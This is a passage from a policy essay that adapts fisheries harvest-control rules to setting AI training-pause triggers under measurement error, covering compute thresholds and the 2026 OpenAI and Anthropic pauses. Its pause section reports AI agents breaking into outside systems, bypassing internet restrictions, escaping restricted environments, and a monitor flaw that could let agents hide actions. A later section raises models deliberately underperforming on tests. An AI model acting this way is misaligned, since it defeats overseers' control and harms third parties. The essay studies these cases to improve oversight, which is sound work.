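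| The pause starts two months late | 0.5 doublings | 10.1 hours |
| Both | 0.875 doublings | 7.8 hours |
| Both, and the pause ends two months early | 1.25 doublings | 6.0 hours |

Implementation error alone therefore lowers the trigger from 14.2 to about 7.8 hours. Quarterly tests had already reduced the trigger to 7.1 hours, and implementation error lowers it further to 3.9. Even a developer with perfect tests and immediate results would need a trigger of about 17.4 hours instead of 32.

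A developer can use the same arithmetic to decide what to improve. Halving the estimation error would raise the 7.8-hour trigger to 11.6 hours, while starting on time would raise it to 11.0. The gains are similar, but starting on time may be much easier, since it requires clear authority and a rehearsed procedure instead of a new set of long tasks. When progress is faster, capability grows more during a delay, so the trigger must be lower. If capability doubled every two months, the same late and partial pause would allow 1.75 doublings, and the trigger would have to be 4.2 hours.

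Sethi and colleagues treated implementation error as random, but that assumption is probably too generous to AI developers. A fishing fleet may catch less than its quota because of bad weather, whereas a developer is much less likely to pause earlier or more completely than the rule requires. Most of a developer's implementation error will therefore be a bias towards doing too little.

### The pauses of 2026

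OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed their own work twice in 2026.

| Pause | What it covered | What preceded it | Has it ended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release; its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer | The Hugging Face attack and early signs that Astra might have dangerous hacking ability | Yes, and the largest run restarted on 28 August |
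| Anthropic, summer | Higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments and outside cybersecurity evaluations | Break-ins by its own models during tests | It lasted several weeks by Anthropic's account; the exact end is unclear |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool-using operation of its most capable models | An agent in training got around its internet restrictions | Yes, on 1 October |
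| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training for its next model | No specific incident | No, it is due to last until at least January 2027 |

The August pause came closest to being a response to a capability threshold, although OpenAI gave equal prominence to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI restarted its largest run four days before its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. At that level, a model with the right tools and access can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI had made the restart conditional on evidence about its safeguards, so the Critical classification did not rule it out.

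Anthropic announced its first pause on 31 August, a month after disclosing that its models had broken into three organisations' systems during misconfigured tests. The pause applied only to the riskier environments, which are simulated tasks on which a model practises during reinforcement learning. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that such temporary changes were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions, and said companies still seemed to lack serious preventative controls.

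The September pause began with a small but clear implementation error. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the affected training run did not stop automatically, although OpenAI had expected it to. Staff were confused about whether it should have stopped, and they shut it down by hand about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. A delay that long hardly matters for growth in capability, but it could matter a great deal if an agent were attacking another company's computers.

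The pause that followed covered far more than the affected run. OpenAI promised not to resume until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and run further security tests. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that teams of AI agents then tried to break out of OpenAI's restricted environments. They found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training.

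Outsiders could not check this as it happened. OpenAI announced on 23 October that training had resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported several weaknesses from a pilot review of OpenAI's internal system. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified the fixes.

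Anthropic's later pause delays pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei announced the delay on 30 November and said the aim was a higher standard of safety. Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

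Smaller-scale work continues during the delay. Profile.ru's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* cites a footnote in which Amodei says this work will recover part of the lost time, but far from all of it. If it recovered a third, for example, a six-week delay would set progress back by four weeks.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see training begin, and notes that Anthropic released two new models on 9 November. The company's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had mentioned a delay of more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. The blog post accepts that Anthropic probably did move the date, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The prospectus is better evidence than an essay, but it does not show how much work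 stopped.

All four pauses were short compared with the uncertainty in the tests. At one doubling every four months, OpenAI's 11-day pause in September would have delayed progress by about 0.09 doublings and Anthropic's six-week pause by about 0.35, if all progress had stopped. The standard deviation of a single estimate in the running example is 0.7. None of the four pauses was triggered by a preset capability score, so they cannot show whether a developer would obey a trigger rule. They also show that a "pause" may cover one stage of training, one class of tasks or nearly all work on the strongest models, so a rule that doesn't specify what must stop leaves that choice to the developer.

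In June, Anthropic acknowledged the problem of enforcement, warning that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" (quoted in The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*). It added that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

### Testing a rule in simulation

Fisheries scientists can test a rule on simulated fish before using it on real ones. They can do this in a closed-loop simulation, where the result of each decision affects the next. Each simulated year has four steps.

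1. A computer model generates the true stock, which the simulated managers never see.
2. The simulation produces surveys and catch records with realistic errors.
3. The managers estimate the stock from those records and apply their rule.
4. The fleet takes its catch, which changes the true stock for the next year.

After many repetitions, the scientists count how often the stock fell to a dangerous level. The method can reveal problems that a single calculation would not show, because an early mistake changes the situation managers face in later decisions.

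In *Shaping sustainable harvest boundaries for marine populations despite estimation bias*, Goto, Devine and colleagues used this approach for saithe, a predatory fish that European nations catch in the North Sea. They simulated 1,000 populations over 21 years under each version of the rule.

The existing rule has a trigger of 250,000 tonnes of adult fish and a target fishing rate of 0.35, which would remove about 30% of the fish in a year if nothing else killed them. When the estimated stock falls below the trigger, the permitted rate falls in proportion. Raising a fishery trigger therefore makes the rule more cautious, whereas an AI trigger becomes more cautious when it is lowered. The rule must keep the yearly chance of the stock falling below the danger level, about 107,000 tonnes, to 5% or less.

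Goto and colleagues then made the managers overestimate the stock and underestimate fishing by 10 to 50%. Catches rose by 15 to 44% at first, but the stock shrank and catches varied more from year to year. In the long run, the typical catch was no higher than without the bias, while the risk of depletion was 2 to 13 times as high. The original rule could tolerate a bias of up to about 16%.

The next step was to search 192 combinations of trigger and target for the one that gave the largest catch at an acceptable risk.

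| Bias | Best trigger, tonnes | Best target fishing rate | Typical long-term catch, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250,000 | 0.35 | 116,700 |
| 10% | 250,000 | 0.33 | 116,288 |
| 20% | 270,000 | 0.31 | 116,154 |
| 30% | 310,000 | 0.27 | 115,984 |
| 40% | 310,000 | 0.26 | 115,863 |
| 50% | 310,000 | 0.25 | 115,730 |

The best rule raised the trigger by 8 to 24% at biases of 20% or more, and lowered the target by 6 to 29% across the whole range of biases. These changes reduced the long-term catch by less than 1%. But the share of tested combinations that were safe fell from 84% at a bias of 10% to 29% at a bias of 50%, so managers had much less room for further mistakes.

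This result is encouraging for AI because Goto and colleagues did not need to know what caused the bias. A developer could test its rule against an elicitation gap of one or two doublings without knowing which technique its testers had missed. The study also suggests making the response stronger as well as earlier, since the best rule changed both the trigger and the fishing rate. But a rule's tolerance for bias depends on how the simulation is set up. An earlier version of the study, *A precautionary solution to estimation bias in shaping safe harvest boundaries* (Goto, Devine and colleagues, 2020), described the original rule as robust to biases of 10 to 30%.

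A simplified run of the AI example shows how the method would work. A model's true horizon starts at 4 hours and doubles every four months. Testers start a test every three months, take a month to finish each one, and use the 7.1-hour trigger. The tests have no random error, but they may read one doubling too low. The pause may start two months late and allow progress at a quarter of the normal rate for six months.

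| What goes wrong | Order to pause | True horizon when the pause starts | True horizon when the pause ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Month 7 | 13.5 hours | 13.5 hours |
| Tests read one doubling low | Month 10 | 22.6 hours | 22.6 hours |
| The pause is late and partial | Month 7 | 19.0 hours | 24.7 hours |
| Both | Month 10 | 32 hours | 41.5 hours |

The model stays below the danger level of 32 hours with either error alone, but with both it reaches that level just as the pause begins and then passes it. The combination of errors also destroyed the simulated fishery. A developer that checked its tests and its shutdown procedure separately might consider each good enough.

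A full simulation would repeat this thousands of times with random test errors, uneven progress and pauses of varying quality. The developer could then adjust the trigger until the balance of misses and false alarms reflected how harmful it considered each. Implementation error would be the weakest input, because four short pauses with little outside verification are not enough to estimate how late or incomplete the next one would be.

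### Where the fisheries comparison fails

Saithe managers can study an assumed bias of 30% as if it were a property of the survey, because fish do not try to influence its result. In AI, the rule itself might increase the bias as models and developers learn which scores lead to a pause. A model may recognise a test and do worse on purpose, and a developer that wants to keep training has little reason to look for the model's full ability.

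Competitive pressure can also correlate estimation error with implementation error, which the fishery model treats as independent. A company in a close race may test less thoroughly and also pause later. If the correlation between its estimation error and the random part of its implementation error were 0.5, the trigger would fall from 11.8 hours to 9.6. Having one independent body run the tests and another enforce the pause could weaken this correlation.

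Biology also limits how many fish there can be, which is why the simulated managers could distrust a very high reading. Nobody knows of a similar limit on AI capability. Developers also benefit from low scores, which let them continue, whereas fisheries benefit from high counts. The closest equivalent to the fishery result is therefore to distrust a score far below what earlier models and training methods would predict. A surprisingly high score should be checked too, but it may be the first sign of a jump in capability.

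The largest difference is that a miss can be harder to reverse in AI than in a fishery. In the model Sethi and colleagues used, a stock reduced to 20 units would grow back to 83 in three average years if managers closed the fishery. A pause does not make an AI model less capable. The developer can delete the model or lock it away, but the methods that produced it remain, and a rival may be only months behind. If someone has already copied the weights, or the model has escaped human control, even deletion may achieve nothing. Fishery managers can learn the size of their errors from experience and correct the next quota, but an AI developer may have to estimate its errors from simulations, rehearsals and harmless false alarms.

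## Adjusting the trigger to the quality of the measurement

In this section, the danger level stays at 32 hours and only the trigger changes. A developer has reason to change the trigger when its tests get better or worse, or when other evidence already suggests how capable a model is likely to be.

### A margin that grows with the error

The trigger of 14.2 hours assumes that every test has a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings. A developer can recalculate the margin, zσ, from the error of each test. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6, 5 to 66 hours, implies a standard deviation of about 0.95 doublings, which lowers the trigger to 10.7 hours. METR measured Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, so the adjusted trigger would have required a pause and the unadjusted one would not have.

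Scaling the margin this way gives developers a reason to measure more precisely. Each tenth of a doubling that a developer removes from σ raises the trigger by 0.17 doublings, or about 20 days of progress. The developer can weigh those days against the cost of writing more tasks. The most it can gain is 4.7 months, because the trigger should not exceed 32 hours even with a perfect test.

The lower-bound convention instead lets developers with worse tests train longer, and a developer with bad enough tests might never have to pause. Each tenth of a doubling added to σ postpones the pause by about 24 days. A developer whose error grew from 0.7 to 1.4 doublings would therefore gain 5.5 months of training, whereas it would lose 4.7 months under the error-scaled rule.

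The error-scaled rule still depends on the developer reporting σ honestly. If the true value is 0.7 doublings but the developer reports 0.35, a model that measures just under 21 hours can continue training with a 20% chance of being past the danger level, instead of the intended 4.8%. Independent testers could set a minimum σ for each kind of test and lower it only when separate evaluations of the same model agree more closely. This would fit the advice in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) that thresholds should include margins of safety for uncertainty and that independent organisations should help set them.

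### Adding a forecast

Testers usually have some idea of a model's capability before they test it, from the trend of earlier models or the computing power used in training. Suppose a forecast f has a standard deviation of φ doublings, and its error is independent of the test's. As before, the best estimate gives the score a weight of w = φ²/(φ² + σ²) and the forecast the rest. The standard deviation of this estimate is

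s = σφ / √(σ² + φ²).

The developer should pause when the estimate reaches D − zs. In terms of the raw score, the rule fires at

trigger = D + (σ²/φ²)(D − f) − zσ√(1 + σ²/φ²).

If φ is 1 doubling and σ is 0.7, the score gets about two-thirds of the weight and s is 0.57 doublings. The developer then pauses once the combined estimate reaches 16.5 hours. The score needed to reach that estimate depends on the forecast.

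| Forecast | Score at which the rule fires |
|---|---|
| None | 14.2 hours |
| 4 hours | 33 hours |
| 8 hours | 23.5 hours |
| 16 hours | 16.7 hours |
| 32 hours | 11.9 hours |

The accepted probability of a miss is 1 in 21 in every row. A score of 20 hours probably overstates the ability of a model expected to reach 8, but it is more believable from a model expected to reach 16. Keeping the probability fixed therefore requires changing the raw score that sets off the trigger. If the trend doubles every four months, that score falls by about 29% in that time. If the score is fixed instead, the probability of a miss differs for each new model.

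Developers already use forecasts this way, though without the arithmetic. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic judged it well below the company's threshold for biological and similar weapons but expected its successors to come close. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company therefore decided to protect its next leading model even if tests had not yet shown a need. In 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview crossed an early-warning level for cyberattacks. Newman and colleagues report that Google thought a revised model might reach the critical level within months, so it sped up its work on safeguards.

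### When the forecast is wrong

A forecast does the most damage when capability jumps unexpectedly, because the developer's rule then treats much of a real jump as measurement error. Suppose a new training method brings a model to 32 hours when the trend predicted 8. A developer that ignored the forecast would miss this model in 4.8% of tests, while one that used the forecast would miss it in 26%. If the trend had predicted 4 hours, the developer using the forecast would miss the model in 53% of tests.

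The formula is correct if its inputs are correct. With φ at 1 doubling, a model should exceed its forecast by two doublings about once in 44 times, and by three doublings about once in 740. If jumps this large are more common than that, φ is too small or the normal distribution is the wrong shape.

Forecasters can estimate φ from their own record. If φ is really 2 doublings, the trigger for a model expected at 8 hours falls from 23.5 to 16.1 hours. Forecasters can also account explicitly for jumps in capability. If they allow a 10% chance that capability has already risen two doublings above the trend, the trigger falls from 23.5 to about 19 hours.

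A stricter safeguard is to let the forecast lower the trigger but never raise it above 14.2 hours. A model that really is at 8 hours, as forecast, would then cause a false alarm 12% of the time instead of 1%. But a developer could not postpone a pause by producing a low forecast, and a quick second test could keep most of the false alarms short.

If that second test is ordered only when a score is surprising, the usual standard of two standard deviations, counting the errors of both the score and the forecast, is too high. For a model expected at 8 hours, it would require a score of 43 hours, far past the point at which the rule should have triggered. One standard deviation would require 18.6 hours, which is more useful.

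### When the tests stop measuring

When a model solves nearly every task in a test, the test is saturated and gives only a lower bound on the model's ability. Suppose the forecast is 16 hours and the test works well only up to 16 hours. Before the test, the chance that the model is past 32 hours is 16%. A reading of exactly 16 hours would reduce that chance to 4%, and the developer could continue. If the result is only "at least 16 hours", the chance rises to 31%, and the developer should pause.

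A saturated result should count as reaching the trigger until a harder test provides an upper bound on the model's capability, because otherwise the rule would be weakest for the most capable models.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that most public multiple-choice benchmarks for biological risk had saturated rapidly. On one virology test, Anthropic used the human expert average of 22.1% as its threshold. By the time it tested Claude Opus 4, Anthropic considered the test saturated because the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 had exceeded that average.

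Passing an easy test does not prove that a model is dangerous. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests alone could not establish that the risk was high. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity".

### Acting when danger cannot be ruled out

*Activating ASL3 protections* explains that Anthropic's rule required stronger protections if a model had reached a capability threshold, or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below one. Anthropic therefore had to show that a model was safe enough for the ordinary protections. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), though it had not determined that the model needed it.

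The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use weapons of mass destruction. To test this, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People with ordinary internet access scored 25% ± 13% on average. Those who also had Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63% ± 13%, 2.53 times as high. In its threat analysis, Anthropic had classed a ratio of 2.8 or less as acceptable risk and a ratio of 5 or more as significant additional risk.

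The result was below the acceptable limit, but Anthropic considered it too close to the limit to rule out the need for ASL-3. A rough calculation, which assumes symmetric errors on a logarithmic scale and no other evidence, supports this. If the ranges are 95% intervals, the chance that the true ratio exceeded 2.8 was about 36%. If they are standard deviations between participants, it was about 29%. Both are far above the 4.8% that the cost-ratio rule allows in the running example.

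The 5-times level could not have provided a warning because, as *Claude 4 You* points out, five times a control score of 25% is 125%. Even perfect scores would have been only 4 times the control score. The trial could support ruling the danger out, but with that control group it could not confirm the danger on this measure.

Other results were mixed. Anthropic had two long virology tasks on which a score under 50% would count towards ruling the danger out and a score over 80% towards ruling it in. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. However, it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, below Anthropic's threshold of 27, and everyone in the planning trial made critical errors.

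The decision triggered safeguards rather than a pause in development. Anthropic added classifiers, AI models that check requests and answers and block dangerous biological help. It also used more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. These measures were much cheaper than stopping development, since Anthropic expected them to add moderate computing costs and wrongly block some requests. Under the cost-ratio rule, their trigger should therefore be low. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, the company's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said it wanted to "bias towards caution" when it could not rule out the risk.

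Later evidence suggests that the danger from models of that period may have been modest. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks resembling the steps for producing a virus. One group could use leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers, and 5.2% of that group completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

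So few people finished that the comparison is weak evidence by itself. Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62). This estimate is a better guide to practical help than a written plan, but it cannot show that ASL-3 was a false alarm. The trial also began in June 2025, and its results came out the following February, nearly two doublings later in the running example. By then developers had released more capable models.

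Anthropic had reserved the right to remove the protections if further testing showed that Opus 4 did not need them, but it kept improving them instead. It has continued to err on the side of caution with newer models. It released Claude Sonnet 5.5 "treating it as having CB-1 capabilities", where CB-1 is a level in its newer classification of chemical and biological risk. A temporary precaution can easily become permanent when new models arrive faster than good evidence about them.

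OpenAI reached a conclusion about Astra much faster. On 6 August 2026, after only a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, it concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company restricted work on the model and began monitoring it for risky actions wherever it ran as an agent, including in training. The two-week pause in wider training was a separate decision, which OpenAI links to the Hugging Face attack.

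By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to classify Astra as Critical. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system.

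The August precaution was therefore not a false alarm by OpenAI's later standard. OpenAI also gave a Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model of the same generation. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that the model helped develop working attacks for 588 previously unknown flaws in the Linux kernel.

OpenAI needed less than four weeks to settle its question, partly because a computer can show whether an attack works. Testing whether novices can produce a virus requires people, a laboratory and months of work. Precautions triggered by a "cannot rule out" rule are therefore likely to last longer for biology than for hacking.

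Neither company stated how low the probability of danger had to be for the danger to count as ruled out. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 64% on the two virology tasks, in the range where Anthropic required further evaluation, yet Anthropic decided that the model did not need ASL-3. This judgement was reasonable given the model's weaker results in the planning trial, where it raised scores by a factor of 1.70. But without a stated probability, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic applied the same standard to both models.

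### Graded responses

Under an all-or-nothing rule, a score of 14.1 hours changes nothing and a score of 14.3 hours stops training, although the difference is tiny compared with the measurement error. A graded response avoids this abrupt change by becoming stricter as the estimate rises.

The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), which advises on fishing in the North Atlantic, uses such a rule. Da-Rocha, García-Cutrín and Gutiérrez (2016), in *Harvesting Control Rules that deal with Scientific Uncertainty*, give it as a formula. When the estimated stock B is above a trigger, fleets may fish at the full target rate. Below a lower limit, they must stop. In between,

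permitted rate = target rate × (B − limit) / (trigger − limit).

For Faroese cod, the stock was at 64% of the trigger and the limit was at 53%, so the rule allowed fishing at 23% of the target rate. A small error in the stock estimate would have changed that percentage somewhat, but would not have switched the fishery from fully open to closed.

An AI developer could train at full pace up to an estimate of 3.6 hours, then slow down steadily over the next two doublings, reaching half pace at 7.1 hours and stopping at 14.2 hours. An error of 0.7 doublings in this range would change the pace by 35 percentage points, instead of determining whether any training happened.

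If capability grows in proportion to the pace of training, the model would take 5.5 months to get from 3.6 to 7.1 hours, compared with 4 months at full pace. Reaching 10 hours would take 11 months instead of 6. Progress would keep slowing as the estimate approached 14.2 hours, which is when testers would most need the extra time.

However, halving the pace of training does not make an existing model half as dangerous, and partly closing a security gap may achieve nothing. Graded responses suit measures whose benefit increases steadily, such as slower training, closer monitoring or access for fewer people. Sethi and colleagues found that inaccurate measurements made the best fishing policy more gradual, but in a fishery, harm also builds up gradually as the catch grows.

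### Weaker or stronger when unsure

Economists have studied how strongly to respond under uncertainty since at least 1967, when William Brainard showed that a policymaker who is unsure of an action's effect should usually do less. Suppose an action of size A changes an outcome by aA, where a is uncertain. If the policymaker wants a change of G and minimizes the average squared miss, the best action is

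A = (G / average a) × 1 / (1 + v²),

where v is the standard deviation of a divided by its average. A larger action also makes the outcome more variable, so the policymaker stops short of the full correction.

Suppose an AI developer wants to keep capability one doubling below where it would otherwise be. Each month of pausing prevents 0.25 doublings on average, with a standard deviation of 0.125. If the effect were certain, the developer would pause for 4 months. Brainard's formula, which accounts for the uncertainty, gives a pause of 3.2 months.

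The finding that uncertainty shortens the pause depends on treating too much and too little restraint as equally bad. If the harm is proportional to the size of the miss, and falling short is 20 times as harmful as overshooting, the best pause is about 7.4 months, assuming a normal distribution. That is nearly twice as long as it would be without the uncertainty.

Athanasios Orphanides studied a different problem, in which policymakers have to act on economic data that statisticians later revise. Central banks estimate the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and what it could produce without raising inflation. In the 1970s, American officials believed the economy was far below its capacity. Later estimates showed a much smaller gap, so a policy that responded strongly to the original figures would have kept interest rates too low. In 2002, Orphanides and Simon van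 Norden found that revisions to the estimated gap were about as large as the gap itself.

Orphanides concluded that central banks should respond less to such poorly measured quantities. For AI, this supports giving a noisy score less than full weight, such as the two-thirds it gets in the forecast formula. But a developer that has already combined the score with a forecast should not discount the result again just because the score was noisy.

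Robust control can lead to a stronger response. It is a method for choosing a policy that works acceptably even if the model behind it is somewhat wrong. In *Identifying limit reference points for robust harvest control rules in fisheries management* (2024), Da-Rocha, García-Cutrín and Gutiérrez have managers choose the policy that does best when their model contains the most harmful error possible within a fixed size limit.

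In Da-Rocha and colleagues' model, the worst error is to underestimate how long changes in the number of young fish last. A manager who assumes that good and bad years are unrelated might fish at a constant rate and expect a 5% chance of the stock falling below its limit. If the correlation between one year and the next is really 0.5, the risk under their formula is 7.7%, and at 0.9 it is 24%. The robust policy therefore cuts fishing more steeply as the stock declines and stops it while the stock is larger.

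Their rule of thumb changes the fishing rate by 2% for every 1% that the stock differs from its target, and closes the fishery when the stock falls to half its target. For North Sea saithe, at 76% of the target, it allowed 51% of the target fishing rate, whereas the ICES rule allowed 88%. But it also raises fishing steeply when a stock is above its target. For Arctic cod, at 3.9 times the target, it recommended 6.8 times the target fishing rate, while the ICES rule kept fishing at the target rate.

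An AI developer should not copy that half of the result, since it would mean speeding up development whenever a score was low. That half follows from a goal that treats deviations above and below the target as equally bad, which makes little sense when a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm.

| Approach | What is uncertain | Main assumption | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainard | The effect of the action | Known probabilities and equal costs on both sides | Weaker |
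| Orphanides | The current state of the economy | Large errors in early data | Weaker response to the raw figure |
| Robust control, in the fishery model | How the stock changes over time | The worst model within a set limit | Stronger |

In AI, a lasting change in fish numbers corresponds to an above-trend score that marks the start of faster growth. A developer that treats such a score as a one-off will expect the old doubling time to continue and may test too late. A developer preparing for the worse case would respond strongly to the combined estimate, even after discounting the raw score.

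Robust control could also favour a weaker response than a pause if the most harmful error is believing that a pause will work when it would actually give the lead to a more reckless rival. The developer has to decide which errors are plausible before using the method to identify the worst of them.

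## Moving the threshold as technology and safeguards change

Even a well-chosen danger level can go out of date. Better monitoring might make a 64-hour model safe to train, while a new way of attacking power grids might make a 16-hour model dangerous. If a rule uses computing power as a proxy for capability, the right threshold also changes whenever developers learn to get more capability from the same amount of computation.

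### Compute thresholds in law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's chips perform while training a model. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues explain in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* why it appeals to lawmakers. Developers can't train a model without it, and others can verify it afterwards. Developers can also estimate it before training begins, whereas testers can't measure a model's capability until the model exists. The largest runs cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

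However, compute is only a rough guide to capability. Performance improves with compute but sometimes jumps unexpectedly, and training compute doesn't account for what a model gains by reasoning for longer when people use it. Pistillo and colleagues therefore recommend using the compute threshold to trigger further scrutiny and having a mechanism for updating it.

| Rule | Threshold | Status | How the number changes |
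|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations | In force | The European Commission amends it by delegated act, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In force | The legislature amends the law; a state department recommends changes each year |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Revoked in January 2025 | A new president revoked the whole order |
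| California's SB 1047 | 10^26 operations and a cost above $100 million | Vetoed in September 2024 | Never took effect |

Neither law in force requires a pause. Under the EU law, a provider above the threshold must evaluate its model, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The provider can argue that its model is less capable than expected for a model above the threshold, and the Commission can apply these duties to a model below it. In California, developers above the threshold must publish safety information and report serious incidents, and those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a safety framework. A false alarm under either law is far less burdensome than a needless pause, so the cost-ratio rule would set a lower threshold for these duties than for a pause.

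The two procedures work at different speeds. Parliament and the Council have three months to object to a delegated act and can extend that period by another three. California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendation by 1 January 2027. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, two years after SB 53 did.

### How a fixed number goes out of date

Suppose a capability requires 10^26 operations today. If algorithms become g times as efficient each year, the same capability will require

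10^26 / g^t

operations after t years. The table compares two assumed rates.

| Years from now | Operations needed if efficiency triples each year | Operations needed if it grows sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

If training efficiency triples every year, a model built two years from now would need only a ninth as much compute to reach the same capability, so a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations could miss it. The tenfold difference between the Californian and European thresholds equals about 25 months of progress at that rate, or about 15 months if efficiency grows roughly sixfold a year.

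In the running example, the time horizon doubles three times in a year, and Anthropic's hypothetical baseline has effective compute growing ninefold in the same time. If the two growth rates correspond, each doubling of the horizon requires about 2.1 times as much effective compute. On this rough conversion, if the fixed threshold originally corresponded to a horizon of 4 hours, after two years it would let through models with horizons of nearly 32 hours at the slower rate of progress (three doublings) or nearly 120 hours at the faster one (almost five).

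SB 1047 would have added a second source of drift, the falling price of computing, because a model had to exceed both the compute threshold and the cost threshold. If $100 million bought exactly 10^26 operations when the law took effect and the price of computing halved in two years, the law would then cover only models trained with more than 2 × 10^26 operations. The capability that originally took 10^26 operations would by then need 1.1 × 10^25, so the effective threshold would be 18 times too high.

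A fixed threshold could remain right if the capability level at which models become dangerous rose as fast as algorithmic efficiency. At the slower rate of efficiency gains, the 10^26 threshold would still work after two years if better defences meant that models three doublings more capable were no more dangerous than the old ones had been. But nothing connects the two rates, and a regulator would need evidence about the defences before relying on them to offset efficiency gains.

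### Moving the error into the efficiency figure

A law could lower the threshold automatically by dividing it by an assumed g each year. This avoids waiting for new legislation but makes the threshold depend on the assumed g. If the law assumes that efficiency triples each year when it really grows sixfold, the threshold will be twice as high as it should be after one year, four times as high after two and eight times as high after three. Under the rough conversion, the fourfold error after two years equals 1.9 doublings of the horizon, or more than seven months of progress in the running example. The adjusted threshold is still much better than a fixed one, which would be 36 times too high after the same two years.

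A regulator that cannot decide between the two rates might take their geometric mean, 4.2, which would put the threshold after two years at 5.6 × 10^24. That threshold would be off by a factor of two whichever rate is right. But if a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the regulator should use the faster rate's threshold, 2.8 × 10^24, unless it thinks that rate has less than a 1 in 21 chance of being right.

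The rate could also change suddenly. Pachocki, writing for OpenAI, thinks AI could conceivably produce many fundamental advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027. He bases this on OpenAI's experience in mathematics, where it had given its models open problems for more than a year before one began to produce groundbreaking results. He attributes the steep improvement in OpenAI's pretraining during 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, but says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

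If AI doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, a threefold yearly efficiency gain would become ninefold. The compute needed for a capability would then fall from 10^26 operations to 1.2 × 10^24 in two years, about a ninth of what a formula based on the old rate would predict. Such a formula would therefore be least accurate when AI research was speeding up most.

Adjusting a compute threshold for efficiency gains moves the estimation error into the efficiency figure rather than removing it. A regulator can count operations almost exactly and still set the threshold badly because that figure is wrong. Estimating it requires comparing the capabilities of models trained at different times, which brings back the measurement problems that the compute threshold was meant to avoid.

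### Using evaluations to recalibrate compute limits

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a global "pause button" that would stop training runs above a compute threshold through controls on chips, supply chains and sales. It opposes using evaluations as the main trigger because tests for known dangers can't detect unknown ones. An expert panel would meet regularly to revise the compute threshold, using broad capability tests to help choose the new number.

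When a new model matches an earlier model's performance with less compute, the panel can lower the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations, based on a reference model trained with that amount, and a newer model gets the same score with only 4 × 10^25 training operations. The panel could then lower the threshold to 4 × 10^25.

It should probably move it further. If each model's estimate has a standard deviation of 0.7 doublings and the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the difference between the two has a standard deviation of

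0.7 × √(2 × (1 − 0.8)) = 0.44 doublings.

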